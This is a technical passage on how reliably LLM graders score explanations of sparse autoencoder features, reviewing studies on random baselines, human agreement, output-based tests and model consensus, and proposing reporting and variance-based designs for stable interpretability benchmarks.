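With the wrong explanation, every score was close to its chance level of 0 or 0.5. On the natural windows, Jev scored higher with the real explanation than with the wrong one for 46 of the 49 features, and Llama 8b did so for 41. About 0.285 of Jev's score on these windows came from picking out tokens within texts, so it did more than recognise the active texts.

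Jev also scored above the limit for predictions that give every token in a text the same value. That limit averaged 0.166 on these texts. Jev's margin over it is less certain, because the difference was no longer significant after Chen corrected for the number of tests. Jev is a commercial model with undisclosed architecture and training data, so its results don't show how other graders behave. Llama 8b is open, but it reached only 59% of Jev's score.

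A large drop in score when explanations are shuffled removes one reason to distrust the score, because it shows that the explanation helps the grader. But an explanation can pass this test and still be too broad. For example, "the word stop" would easily beat a random explanation for a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

### Features of random transformers

People can also conclude too much from an accurate explanation. Researchers often treat high interpretability scores as a sign that an SAE has found something the language model learned. One way to test this assumption is to score SAEs trained on models that have learned nothing.

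Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
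- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70b explain them and grade the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The averages appear only in graphs, but scores for some individual features show the rough range. Sixteen features of the trained 6.9b model had AUCs from 0.63 to 0.99, averaging 0.85. Control features from layers 0 and 4 scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

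The scores of trained and random versions were less similar in small models. This fits the earlier finding in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The control suggests that random models can score so well because they respond to the same word in a similar way each time, even though they haven't learned what it means. An SAE can turn that regularity into features that fire on a single word, which are easy to describe. Giving each occurrence of a word a new vector removes the regularity, and the scores fall to chance.

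The features that Heap and colleagues print fit this account. In the random models, one feature fires on "trainers" in all its strongest examples, another on "small", and a third on "tasks". The researchers also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers. In the random models, it tended to stay low, and features with a wider spread tended to get lower scores. The trained model had some features that fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

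The explainer sometimes missed the simple pattern. One feature's strongest examples all contained "Stark", but the explainer described it as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another feature fired on "lat" in its strongest examples, but its explanation covered common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". So easy features don't guarantee good explanations and may not account for all of the similarity in scores.

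Whether the result counts against the score depends on how people use the score. If a feature of a random model fires on "small" and is explained that way, a high score is correct. It would be wrong only as evidence that the model had learned a concept. Similarly, Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't establish that SAEs find something extra in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

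### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains the directions that rebuild the activations. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

| Version | What stays random | What training can change |
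|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The directions | When features fire |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The directions, mostly | When features fire, and the directions within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their starting point |
| Frozen encoder | The combination of activations to which each feature responds | The threshold for firing, and the directions |

GPT-4o mini explained and graded 200 features from each SAE. The detection test used 50 activating and 50 random texts, so guessing would score 0.5. The abstract reports scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For one design, BatchTopK, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

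The gap of 0.02 is too small to interpret from one run. If scores vary across features with a standard deviation of about 0.12, the standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 0.012. The true gap could then be anywhere from about zero to 0.044, which would be large enough to matter in a benchmark.

Which part of the SAE is random also matters, because detection scores depend only on when a feature fires, and the encoder controls that. Both versions with a frozen or partly frozen decoder had a trained encoder, so their features could still fire on meaningful patterns. Chanin found the same insensitivity in SAEBench after shuffling a trained SAE's directions. These results are good evidence that the score can't show whether an SAE has found the right directions, but much weaker evidence that random features would score highly.

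The soft-frozen decoder isn't fully random either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction restricted in this way has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature. But a direction that starts at right angles to the feature, as random directions nearly do in a space with 2,304 dimensions, can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6. This freedom to move clearly improved the reconstruction of the activations. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE explained 79% of their variance, compared with 43% to 57% for the versions with fully frozen directions and 85% for the trained SAE.

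Two further tests compared trained and restricted SAEs on sparse probing and on editing single facts. The trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons, so the abstract's claim that the two "match" is too strong, although many of the gaps were small.

One objection to the study is that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of features, in which case single directions needn't be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer features one at a time, so a dictionary whose features work only in groups wouldn't serve that purpose. They also tested small groups by letting a classifier use five features, and trained SAEs were 3% to 8% better than the best restricted version. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

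The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for automated graders, because it is the only one of the three that randomises what the features respond to. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. With 100 texts per feature, a score of 0.7 is too far above 0.5 to be luck, so some random features do fire on patterns that a short text can describe, but most don't, and they score lower. In Chanin's similar test, an SAE with random weights also scored clearly below the trained one.

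## When graders disagree, what can show which is right?

Shuffling the explanations can show that a score is worthless, but not which of two graders is right about a particular feature. That requires a reference from outside the graders. Researchers have tried human judgement, test cases with known answers, a feature's effect on the model's output, and consensus among several models.

### People who rate explanations

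Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against 700 texts in total, with at least five texts per feature. The scale ran from 1, for an explanation unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that describes which tokens activate the feature. The average ratings had these Spearman correlations with the automated scores:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
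| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

The sample is small, so fuzzing's lead over detection could be chance, even though both metrics scored the same explanations. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection. The gap between these two metrics and the bottom two is too large to be chance.

The human ratings can also miss that an explanation is too broad. The top mark is for describing the active tokens, so the scale seems to assume that the feature fires on the text being rated. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a person who saw only activating texts could fairly give "the word stop" a 4 every time. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that asking people whether an explanation fits the most strongly activating examples measures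 only recall, the share of activating examples that the explanation covers. If a human rating of this kind contradicts a grader that calls an explanation too broad, the grader may well be right.

### People who take the grader's test

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same questions. Paulo and Belrose did this for intruder detection, in which the grader has to find the odd text out. They took the test themselves on 56 features, usually with 10 to 20 prompts per feature, and found the intruder 65% of the time. Their accuracy on each feature correlated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (Spearman 0.85, Pearson 0.84). The Pearson correlation was between 0.77 and 0.83 for three other large models, and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8b.

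Claude's correlation with the human scores is close to the highest one could expect. With 15 prompts, a person's score for one feature has a standard error of about 0.11. If the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.22, noise would limit the Pearson correlation to about 0.88, even if the person and Claude were equally good at every feature. The human scores were mostly higher than Claude's, however.

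Two people also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87 on 40 features. But each person saw only three to five prompts per feature. Under the same assumptions, two equally able people with separate prompts would reach a correlation of only about 0.52. The two probably answered the same prompts, which would raise the correlation without showing that they would rank the features alike on new prompts. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one person and 0.69 with the other. With so few features, that difference could easily be due to chance.

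The raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the method well and had an interest in its success. They could also remember earlier prompts for the same feature, which the models couldn't, although Paulo and Belrose mixed the features to limit this.

The intruder detection results support using a large model in place of a person to judge whether a feature has a recognisable pattern. They can't show which grader is right about an explanation, because intruder detection doesn't use explanations.

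### Experts who score worse than the software

Human judgement and automated scores came into open conflict in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2b. One set came from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for automated explanation and scoring. Another came from an AI agent that could test its guesses on new texts and amplify features. The third came from interpretability researchers, who could do the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded all three sets:

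| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts had the best average score on only one feature. Yet when Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand, they rejected 19. Seven didn't fit the range of texts that activate the feature, seven missed that the feature is mainly about the model's next word, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

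Did the experts fail, or did the score? The examples point to different answers.

For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "so far", and it scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Any text that fits the first explanation also fits the second, so a grader using the second should recognise at least as many activating texts. The second could lose points only on non-activating texts that contain one of the added phrases, and those would be rare in a random sample. If the test had equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts and the grader rejected all the non-activating ones, a score of 59% means it recognised only 18% of the activating ones. The grader almost certainly failed to apply a correct explanation.

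Another feature seems to prepare the model for a next word related to applications. The expert explained it that way and scored 55%, while Delphi's explanation described the input texts and scored 85.5%. Detection measures how well an explanation predicts where a feature fires, but the expert had described the feature's effect on the output. The low score therefore needn't be a grading mistake, and the expert's explanation may still be more useful to someone who wants to change the model's output.

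The third example is harder to judge. An expert described a feature as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this explanation scored 30.5% in detection and 26.5% in fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand. An explanation with no information should score about 50%, so the grader either applied this one backwards or rejected nearly everything in a test with more activating than non-activating texts. But "nonstandard" is vague, and a human reader might have struggled to apply it too.

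The embedding scores suggest that the experts usually had the right topic, because their explanations scored nearly the same as the others on the one metric that doesn't need a grader's judgment. Parkhamchuk and Payne think careful explanations score badly because they include qualifications that lead the grader to make mistakes. The experts added these qualifications to try to cover a feature's weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest ones.

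They also take the result as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how high the scores can go. The experts' 58% adds little to that argument, because other explanations of the same features scored above 80%.

Graders don't mark down human writing in general. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, human explanations of 100 features did about as well as Llama's in fuzzing and detection, and better in simulation (a median of 0.36 against 0.29) and on the embedding metric (0.71 against 0.67). Nor is there independent evidence that the experts on LessWrong wrote better explanations, since Parkhamchuk and Payne both set the criteria and judged the explanations. A direct test would have people who wrote none of the explanations use each set to sort the same texts. The grader would be at fault if these people did well with the experts' explanations, and the explanations would be at fault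 if they did as badly as Haiku.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can't look up the correct explanation of an SAE feature, but they can build test cases where they know the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes doing this for a whole model by compiling a simple program into its weights or training it to follow a structure chosen in advance. *FIND* (2023) is a benchmark of functions with known structure. The system under test chooses inputs, such as country names, observes the outputs and describes the function. Researchers can then compare the description with the function's definition or use it to predict the function's outputs.

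Such a test can prove that an explainer or grader got something wrong, but it doesn't show how often the same mistake would occur on real features, because learned features may be much messier than functions that someone designed.

Oikarinen and colleagues apply the idea to metrics. They start with a neuron and its correct concept, damage the concept's labels in a known way, and check whether the score falls. In the missing labels test, they delete each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add positive labels at random until there are twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. For a metric to pass, its score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests.

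Only 5 of 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), F1 and intersection over union. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of predicted activations that are real, with recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Balanced accuracy detected missing labels for 99% of the real neurons, but extra labels for only 54%. AUC was only slightly better at detecting extra labels, at 59%.

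The reason is that most concepts are rare. Suppose a feature fires on a share $f$ of all texts, and an explanation covers all of them plus an equal number of others. It still recognises every activating text, and it wrongly accepts only $f/(1-f)$ of the rest, so balanced accuracy falls by

$$\frac{f}{2(1-f)}$$

which is almost nothing when $f$ is small. F1 falls to 2/3 however rare the feature is, because half of the predicted activations are wrong. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of texts, the scores are:

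| Explanation | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covers half of the activating texts | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Covers all of them and as many others | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Detection with random negatives estimates this balanced accuracy, so it has the same weakness. With 100 random negatives, there is about a 10% chance that at least one would reveal that the explanation is too broad. A detection score of 0.95 on random texts therefore doesn't refute a grader's judgment that an explanation is too broad.

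Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories in place of the random labels. This addresses the possible objection that real explanations don't go wrong by adding random texts.

They also ran a second test on neurons with known concepts, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where training ties each neuron to one class. They scored many pairs of neurons and concepts and checked whether the correct pairs came out on top. A value of 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one, and guessing gives about 0:

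| Metric | How well it separates correct from incorrect pairs |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation, strongest and random inputs | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy scores almost as well as F1 here, although it failed the extra labels test. Most of the incorrect concepts were probably unrelated to the neuron, and any reasonable metric can reject those. The failure matters when the choice is between the right explanation and a broader version of it.

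The last row concerns simulation, which usually draws half of its texts from the strongest activations. Correlation was the best metric on ordinary samples but one of the worst on samples drawn this way. It also failed the extra labels test on them, because strongly activating texts can't show that an explanation is too broad.

These tests compare formulas, not grading models, so they can show that a metric would miss some kinds of error but not whether Claude or Llama labeled a text correctly. Neurons in a classifier's last layer also have clearer meanings than most SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that every neuron has a single correct description, since some respond to several unrelated things or to patterns that have no name. Two graders could then score different explanations of the same feature highest, with each explanation partly right.

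### Effects on the model's output

An explanation of where a feature fires may not describe what the feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on texts about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Only the two observations together suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

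They therefore test each description twice. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini is given the description and the three sets of texts, and has to pick the set that matches. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

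The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, for SAEs of two models. The first method describes a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. The second uses the words that the feature's direction points to in the model's output vocabulary, and the third uses the words that become more likely when the researchers amplify the feature.

| Basis of the description | Llama 3.1 8B: input | Llama 3.1 8B: output | GPT-2 small: input | GPT-2 small: output |
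|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Output vocabulary | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Effect of amplification | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| Activating texts and amplification | 65.8 | 48.9 | 58.8 | 47.2 |

Descriptions from activating texts clearly score best on the input test, and adding output information improves them further. On these SAEs, the methods' scores are much closer on the output test, and most of the differences could be chance, given margins of error of two to three percentage points. The output-based methods lead more clearly on some other SAEs.

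Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two descriptions of each of 100 features by hand, one based on texts that activate the feature and the other on the output vocabulary. They used only descriptions that had passed both the input test and the output test. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output-based description was more general, and for 13% they had no clear relation. Two quite different descriptions can therefore both pass, so when an input test and an output test disagree, neither is necessarily wrong.

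Using effects as a reference still requires a grader, because a language model has to match the description to the texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test "fairly noisy". But the correct answer comes from an experiment on the model being studied, so the grader's choice doesn't determine which match is correct.

Intervention scoring, the method of Paulo and colleagues, replaces the choice among three sets with a probability. A language model calculates how likely the explanation $z$ is after a text that the model wrote with the feature amplified, and after one that it wrote normally:

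$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{amplified})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal})\big]$$

A positive score means that amplifying the feature made the text fit the explanation better. Trained SAEs scored higher than random ones, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones, so the score depends on the explanation.

Across features, scores for explanations written from a feature's effects had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores for explanations written from activating texts. This suggests that some features are easier to describe by what they do. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9b makes the model write words about reputation, but has no simple description in terms of inputs and scored only 0.6 in detection. The correlation doesn't mean that fuzzing gives false explanations higher scores, because the two scores applied to different explanations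 of each feature.

For whole dictionaries, the closest thing to a practical test is Wang and colleagues' comparison of interpretability with steering. The overall correlation was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the link is weak but probably real. It was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared among those with 520 or more. Each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, so the group correlations are rough estimates.

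The steering score also has problems. A language model rates each generated text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is close to zero if any of them is. The average was only between 0.13 and 0.17 for the three models. When most features barely steer, the differences between SAEs are small, and noise can hide part of a real relationship. Low scores probably don't explain the weak link, though, because the correlation was also close to zero (0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22) for features selected for their effect on the next token, whose average scores were higher, between 0.29 and 0.40. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability scores are a poor guide for choosing an SAE to steer with. An explanation can still be correct about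 where a feature fires even if amplifying the feature does nothing useful.

### Consensus among models

Without an outside reference, one can ask several models and trust what they agree on. *DECODE*, the tool that groups similar phrases from three models' explanations, scores their agreement. Each explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) has a weight of 1, split equally among its phrases. The weight of the phrases in a group counts fully if all three explainers contributed to the group, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The consensus score is the sum of the counted weights divided by three.

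Suppose three explainers each write two phrases. All three mention sports, two mention injuries, and the third mentions money instead. The sports group contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, the injuries group contributes half of 2 × 0.5, or 0.5, and money contributes nothing. The consensus score is 2.0/3, or about 0.67.

The tool shows this score next to each explanation's fuzzing, detection and embedding scores, and a person decides what is wrong with the feature, if anything. The person chooses from five labels: the explanations fit, they miss a pattern in the spelling or form of words, they miss a pattern in the context, the feature has no coherent pattern, or two features split one concept arbitrarily.

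In the case study, three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features. They gave final labels by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest. In all three sessions, 45% to 51% of features were labelled as well explained, and nearly all the others as having no coherent pattern. The sessions differed much more on rarer problems, such as a missed pattern in word form, where the count ranged from 70 to 1,187 features.

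To check the labels, one of the tool's developers labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The table compares each method with these reference labels, using F1 averaged over the five categories:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on the automated measures | 0.36 |
| One expert and the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
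| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| Each expert's handmade labels alone | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Each classifier's labels alone | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The last two rows show that the apparent benefit of combining experts comes mostly from replacing classifier labels with handmade ones. The 233 features are exactly those that someone had labelled by hand, so no classifier labels remain when all three experts are combined. Replacing the classifier labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels over the three sessions, while majority voting added only 9. The combined experts did no better than each expert's own handmade labels. Voting had little chance to help, since only 33 features had more than one handmade label.

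The thresholds classified 58% of the features without a coherent pattern as well explained. They recognised only 10% of these features as lacking a pattern, while the experts recognised 67% to 87%. But the cut-off for "well explained" was an average score of 0.35, below the chance level of 0.5, so a stricter cut-off might have let the thresholds recognise more of these features. The reference labels also aren't independent of language models, because the developer consulted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, which had labelled the same features, before settling on each label.

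Consensus among graders is useful only when they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three graders judge whether explanations fit their features, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time, and only 1.5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Now suppose misleading examples cause all three to err on the same 15% of features, and their other errors are independent. Each grader is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 84% of the time, and about 17% of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

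*DECODE* has several possible sources of shared error. All three explainers work from activating texts, and Llama grades every explanation in fuzzing and detection, including its own. The consensus can also influence the people who check it. One expert read the shared phrases before the texts and later reversed three labels as a result. The other two looked at the texts first and had no such reversals.

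Models that look at one feature at a time cannot catch some errors, however many models are used. One expert compared two features side by side. The first fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the second fired only on "state". Each had a reasonable explanation, but the first seemed to fire on every "sta" word except "state", and the expert could see this arbitrary gap only by reading both sets of texts together.

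## What would a stable benchmark fix, repeat and report?

An outside reference can settle a dispute about a few features, but nobody can check thousands of scores that way. The makers of a benchmark have to prevent most errors in advance by choosing what to hold constant, what to repeat and what to publish.

### Publishing the items themselves

A list of settings often isn't enough for other researchers to rebuild a test. Chen found that an update to Delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, reversed the effect of its "center_examples" option, so turning it on now produces texts that aren't centred. Two papers that used Delphi before and after the update could report the same setting and still use different texts. Chen also found that Delphi's training and test examples overlap, so a grader may judge texts the explainer has already seen.

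Chen had to reconstruct the marks behind Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores because the site doesn't store them. In 172 of 25,011 items, the site's stored answers conflict with a separate field that records whether each answer was correct. The average fuzzing score is 0.838 when computed from the answers, 0.821 from that field, and 0.845 as displayed on the site. This range is nearly as wide as the published gap of 0.03 between two Gemma dictionaries.

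The activations used as the answer key for grading can change depending on whether the input includes the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text. When Chen recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's GPT-2 texts with this token, their median correlation with the stored activations was 0.98. Without it, the median correlation was only 0.08, and the first word piece of a text typically accounted for 84% of the SAE's total activation. A researcher could therefore use the right texts and SAE and still have a mostly wrong answer key.

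To prevent these failures, a benchmark should publish each item exactly as it was given to the grader, along with the activations, the explanation, the full prompt and the raw reply. If a licence forbids publishing the texts, their positions in a public corpus would be enough.

Raw replies matter because some have an unusable format. Most of the 2,017 unusable replies from Gemma 3 27b in Chen's experiment were malformed lists, but 210 had only an extra comma at the end, which a more tolerant parser could have accepted. A benchmark needs a fixed rule for handling such replies and should report how many features it loses because of them.

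A benchmark should record the grader's exact weights, their precision, the software and the temperature as well as the model's name, because scores can differ between runs of the same model. Llama 3.1 70b, for example, scored 0.05 higher when Chen reran it. Paulo and colleagues used a version of that model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the code behind Neuronpedia's scores samples the grader's answers at temperature 1, which makes them partly random.

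A stable benchmark should also send some items to the grader twice. Chen did this with Jev, the grader that returns probabilities. Fewer than 10% of its values for single tokens were identical the second time, but the two sets correlated at more than 0.99, so the variation was too small to matter much.

### Chen's four checks

Chen recommends four checks against clues in the items:

- Report the best explanation-free rule's score beside the grader's score.
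- Cut the texts so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere, and include the token that marks the beginning.
- Mark non-activating texts in the same way as activating ones.
- For simulation, report separately how well the grader predicts differences between tokens within a text.

The first check comes with a criterion. Let $S_G$ be the best score that any rule in a chosen set achieves on the items. A grader's score counts as evidence about an explanation $e$ only if

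$$\text{score}(e) > S_G \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S_G$$

where $\tilde e$ is another feature's explanation. Jev met the criterion on the texts that Chen built without a position clue. It scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best rule that always predicts the same position scored 0.015.

The second condition was met by only 0.002, which points to a problem. $S_G$ gets closer to chance as the items improve. In fuzzing with perfectly matched marks, $S_G$ would be 0.5, and a shuffled explanation would exceed it about half the time by luck. It would be better to estimate how much higher the real explanation scores than the shuffled one and the best rule, with a confidence interval for each difference.

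The criterion also covers only the rules that someone thought to try. For instance, centring Delphi's windows makes its fixed mark position useless as a clue. But the code adds further marks, and Chen later found that a rule using one of them still scored 0.994.

Removing a position clue is also easy to get wrong. Chen's first attempt chose each position from the range available for that text, and the strongest activations clustered near both ends. Another joined four short texts into one passage, which only moved the clue. A rule that predicted activity in the middle of each text scored 0.496, slightly higher than Jev's 0.476.

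Marks are easier to fix, by giving each non-activating text the marks of a different activating text.

The check on simulation separates credit for finding the right tokens from credit for recognising the active texts.

All four checks leave out how similar the non-activating texts are to the activating ones, so an explanation that is too broad, such as "the word stop" in the constructed example, could pass every check. A benchmark should include near misses and report results on them separately from results on random texts. The checks also involve no repetition, so a score can pass them and still change with the next draw.

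### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for that problem. Researchers choose one part of the pipeline, such as the draw, corpus or explainer, and run the evaluation several times while changing only that part. Then they compute two measures:

| Measure | Pass mark | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | At least 0.5 | Scores are unreliable across runs |
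| Top-k lift | At least 2 | The best features are unlikely to be the same next time |

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend varying the draw by default, because doing so takes few resources and the draw is often the largest source of instability. Their draw experiment on Pythia took 5,970 calls to language models and about six hours. Each draw for a feature required five calls, one for the explanation and one for each of the four metrics.

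None of the four metrics passes this default check in their data. Across draws, the ICC was at most 0.35 on Pythia and 0.16 on Apertus. If researchers vary only the wording of the explanations, however, simulation, detection and purity all pass the ICC threshold on both models. Because the choice of what to vary affects the result so much, a benchmark should require new draws rather than leave that choice to the person whose method is under test.

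The pass mark for lift is too lenient, since one shared feature can be enough to pass when the lists have ten features out of 250. It also doesn't match the pass mark for ICC. With normally distributed scores, an ICC of 0.5 would produce an average lift of about 6, while an ICC of about 0.15 is enough for a lift of 2. For example, fuzzing's lift across draws on Pythia was 6.2, three times the pass mark, although its scores were close to guessing.

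The ICC threshold should account for the estimate's margin of error. For simulation on Pythia, the ICC between two explainers was 0.57, which passes a threshold of 0.5, but the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.73. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.5 would make passing by chance less likely.

The ICC check is a poor guide to comparisons between dictionaries, although van der Ben and colleagues also propose it for that purpose. For example, detection on Pythia falls below the ICC threshold across draws, even though its average score hardly changed.

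### What the reporting checklist leaves out

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist:

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating texts and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw named as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model and version |
| Stability | ICC, top-k lift or both |

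Each entry in the checklist corresponds to something in the paper's experiments. Those experiments all used one grader, which probably explains why the checklist doesn't include the grader. The paper does name the grader and print its prompts, but another paper could complete the checklist without doing either.

The omission matters because two graders' averages on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing items differed by 0.05, even though the first four checklist entries would be identical for both. The checklist also doesn't cover non-activating texts, although *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* showed that changing only those texts can lower scores substantially.

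A fuller checklist would add these entries:

- the grader, with its version, settings and complete prompt
- the number and kind of non-activating texts, and how the pipeline places any marks
- the formula for the score, and the score that a grader would get without any information
- the rule for choosing features, and how many it excluded
- the share of unusable replies
- the scores of shuffled explanations and of the best explanation-free rule

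The rule for choosing features can depend on a threshold that is important but easy to overlook. Van der Ben and colleagues counted a feature as active if its strongest activation exceeded 0.1 on Pythia or 100 on Apertus, because the two models' activations differ so much in size. Different thresholds would have selected a different set of features.

### Every grader on every draw

Unlike changing one thing at a time, a crossed design, in which every grader scores every feature on every draw, can show whether a second grader would help more than a second draw. All graders see the same explanation and texts within a draw, so differences between their scores come from the graders.

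The score of feature $i$ from grader $g$ on draw $d$ then has these parts:

$$x_{igd} = \mu + f_i + a_g + b_d + (fa)_{ig} + (fb)_{id} + (ab)_{gd} + e_{igd}$$

Here $f_i$ is the lasting difference between feature $i$ and the average feature. The terms $a_g$, $b_d$ and $(ab)_{gd}$ shift the scores of all features together, for example because a grader is harsh. The term $(fa)_{ig}$ is grader $g$'s tendency to score feature $i$ in particular too high or too low, and $(fb)_{id}$ is the effect of draw $d$ on feature $i$ in particular. The term $e_{igd}$ contains everything else.

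If researchers average the scores over $G$ graders and $D$ draws, the reliability of the resulting ranking is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{fa}^2}{G} + \dfrac{\sigma_{fb}^2}{D} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{GD}}$$

More draws don't reduce the grader term, and more graders don't reduce the draw term. Shifts that affect all features together don't change a ranking, so the denominator omits them. They do matter for a fixed cutoff, such as keeping all features above 0.8, so in that case their variances belong in the denominator, divided in the same way as the other terms.

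An analysis of variance supplies the estimates. With $MS$ for the mean squares of the corresponding terms,

$$\hat\sigma_{fa}^2 = \frac{MS_{fa} - MS_e}{D}, \qquad \hat\sigma_{fb}^2 = \frac{MS_{fb} - MS_e}{G}, \qquad \hat\sigma_f^2 = \frac{MS_f - MS_{fa} - MS_{fb} + MS_e}{GD}$$

No published study of SAE features seems to report all of these variances, so the following values are invented. They assume 20 texts per draw and a new explanation for each draw:

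| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between features | 0.0144 |
| Feature by grader | 0.0025 |
| Feature by draw: new explanation | 0.0030 |
| Feature by draw: new texts | 0.0040 |
| Residual | 0.0040 |

With 100 texts per draw instead of 20, the last two variances would fall to 0.0008 each. The formula then gives these reliabilities:

| Graders | Draws | Texts per draw | Verdicts per feature | Reliability |
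|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 300 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 300 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 300 | 0.85 |

With 100 verdicts per feature, five small draws are the best choice here, because they average over five explanations as well as 100 texts. Five graders on one draw help least, since they all depend on the same explanation and 20 texts. With 300 verdicts, adding graders becomes worthwhile. A single grader could not get above 0.85, even with unlimited draws, because its own quirks would remain.

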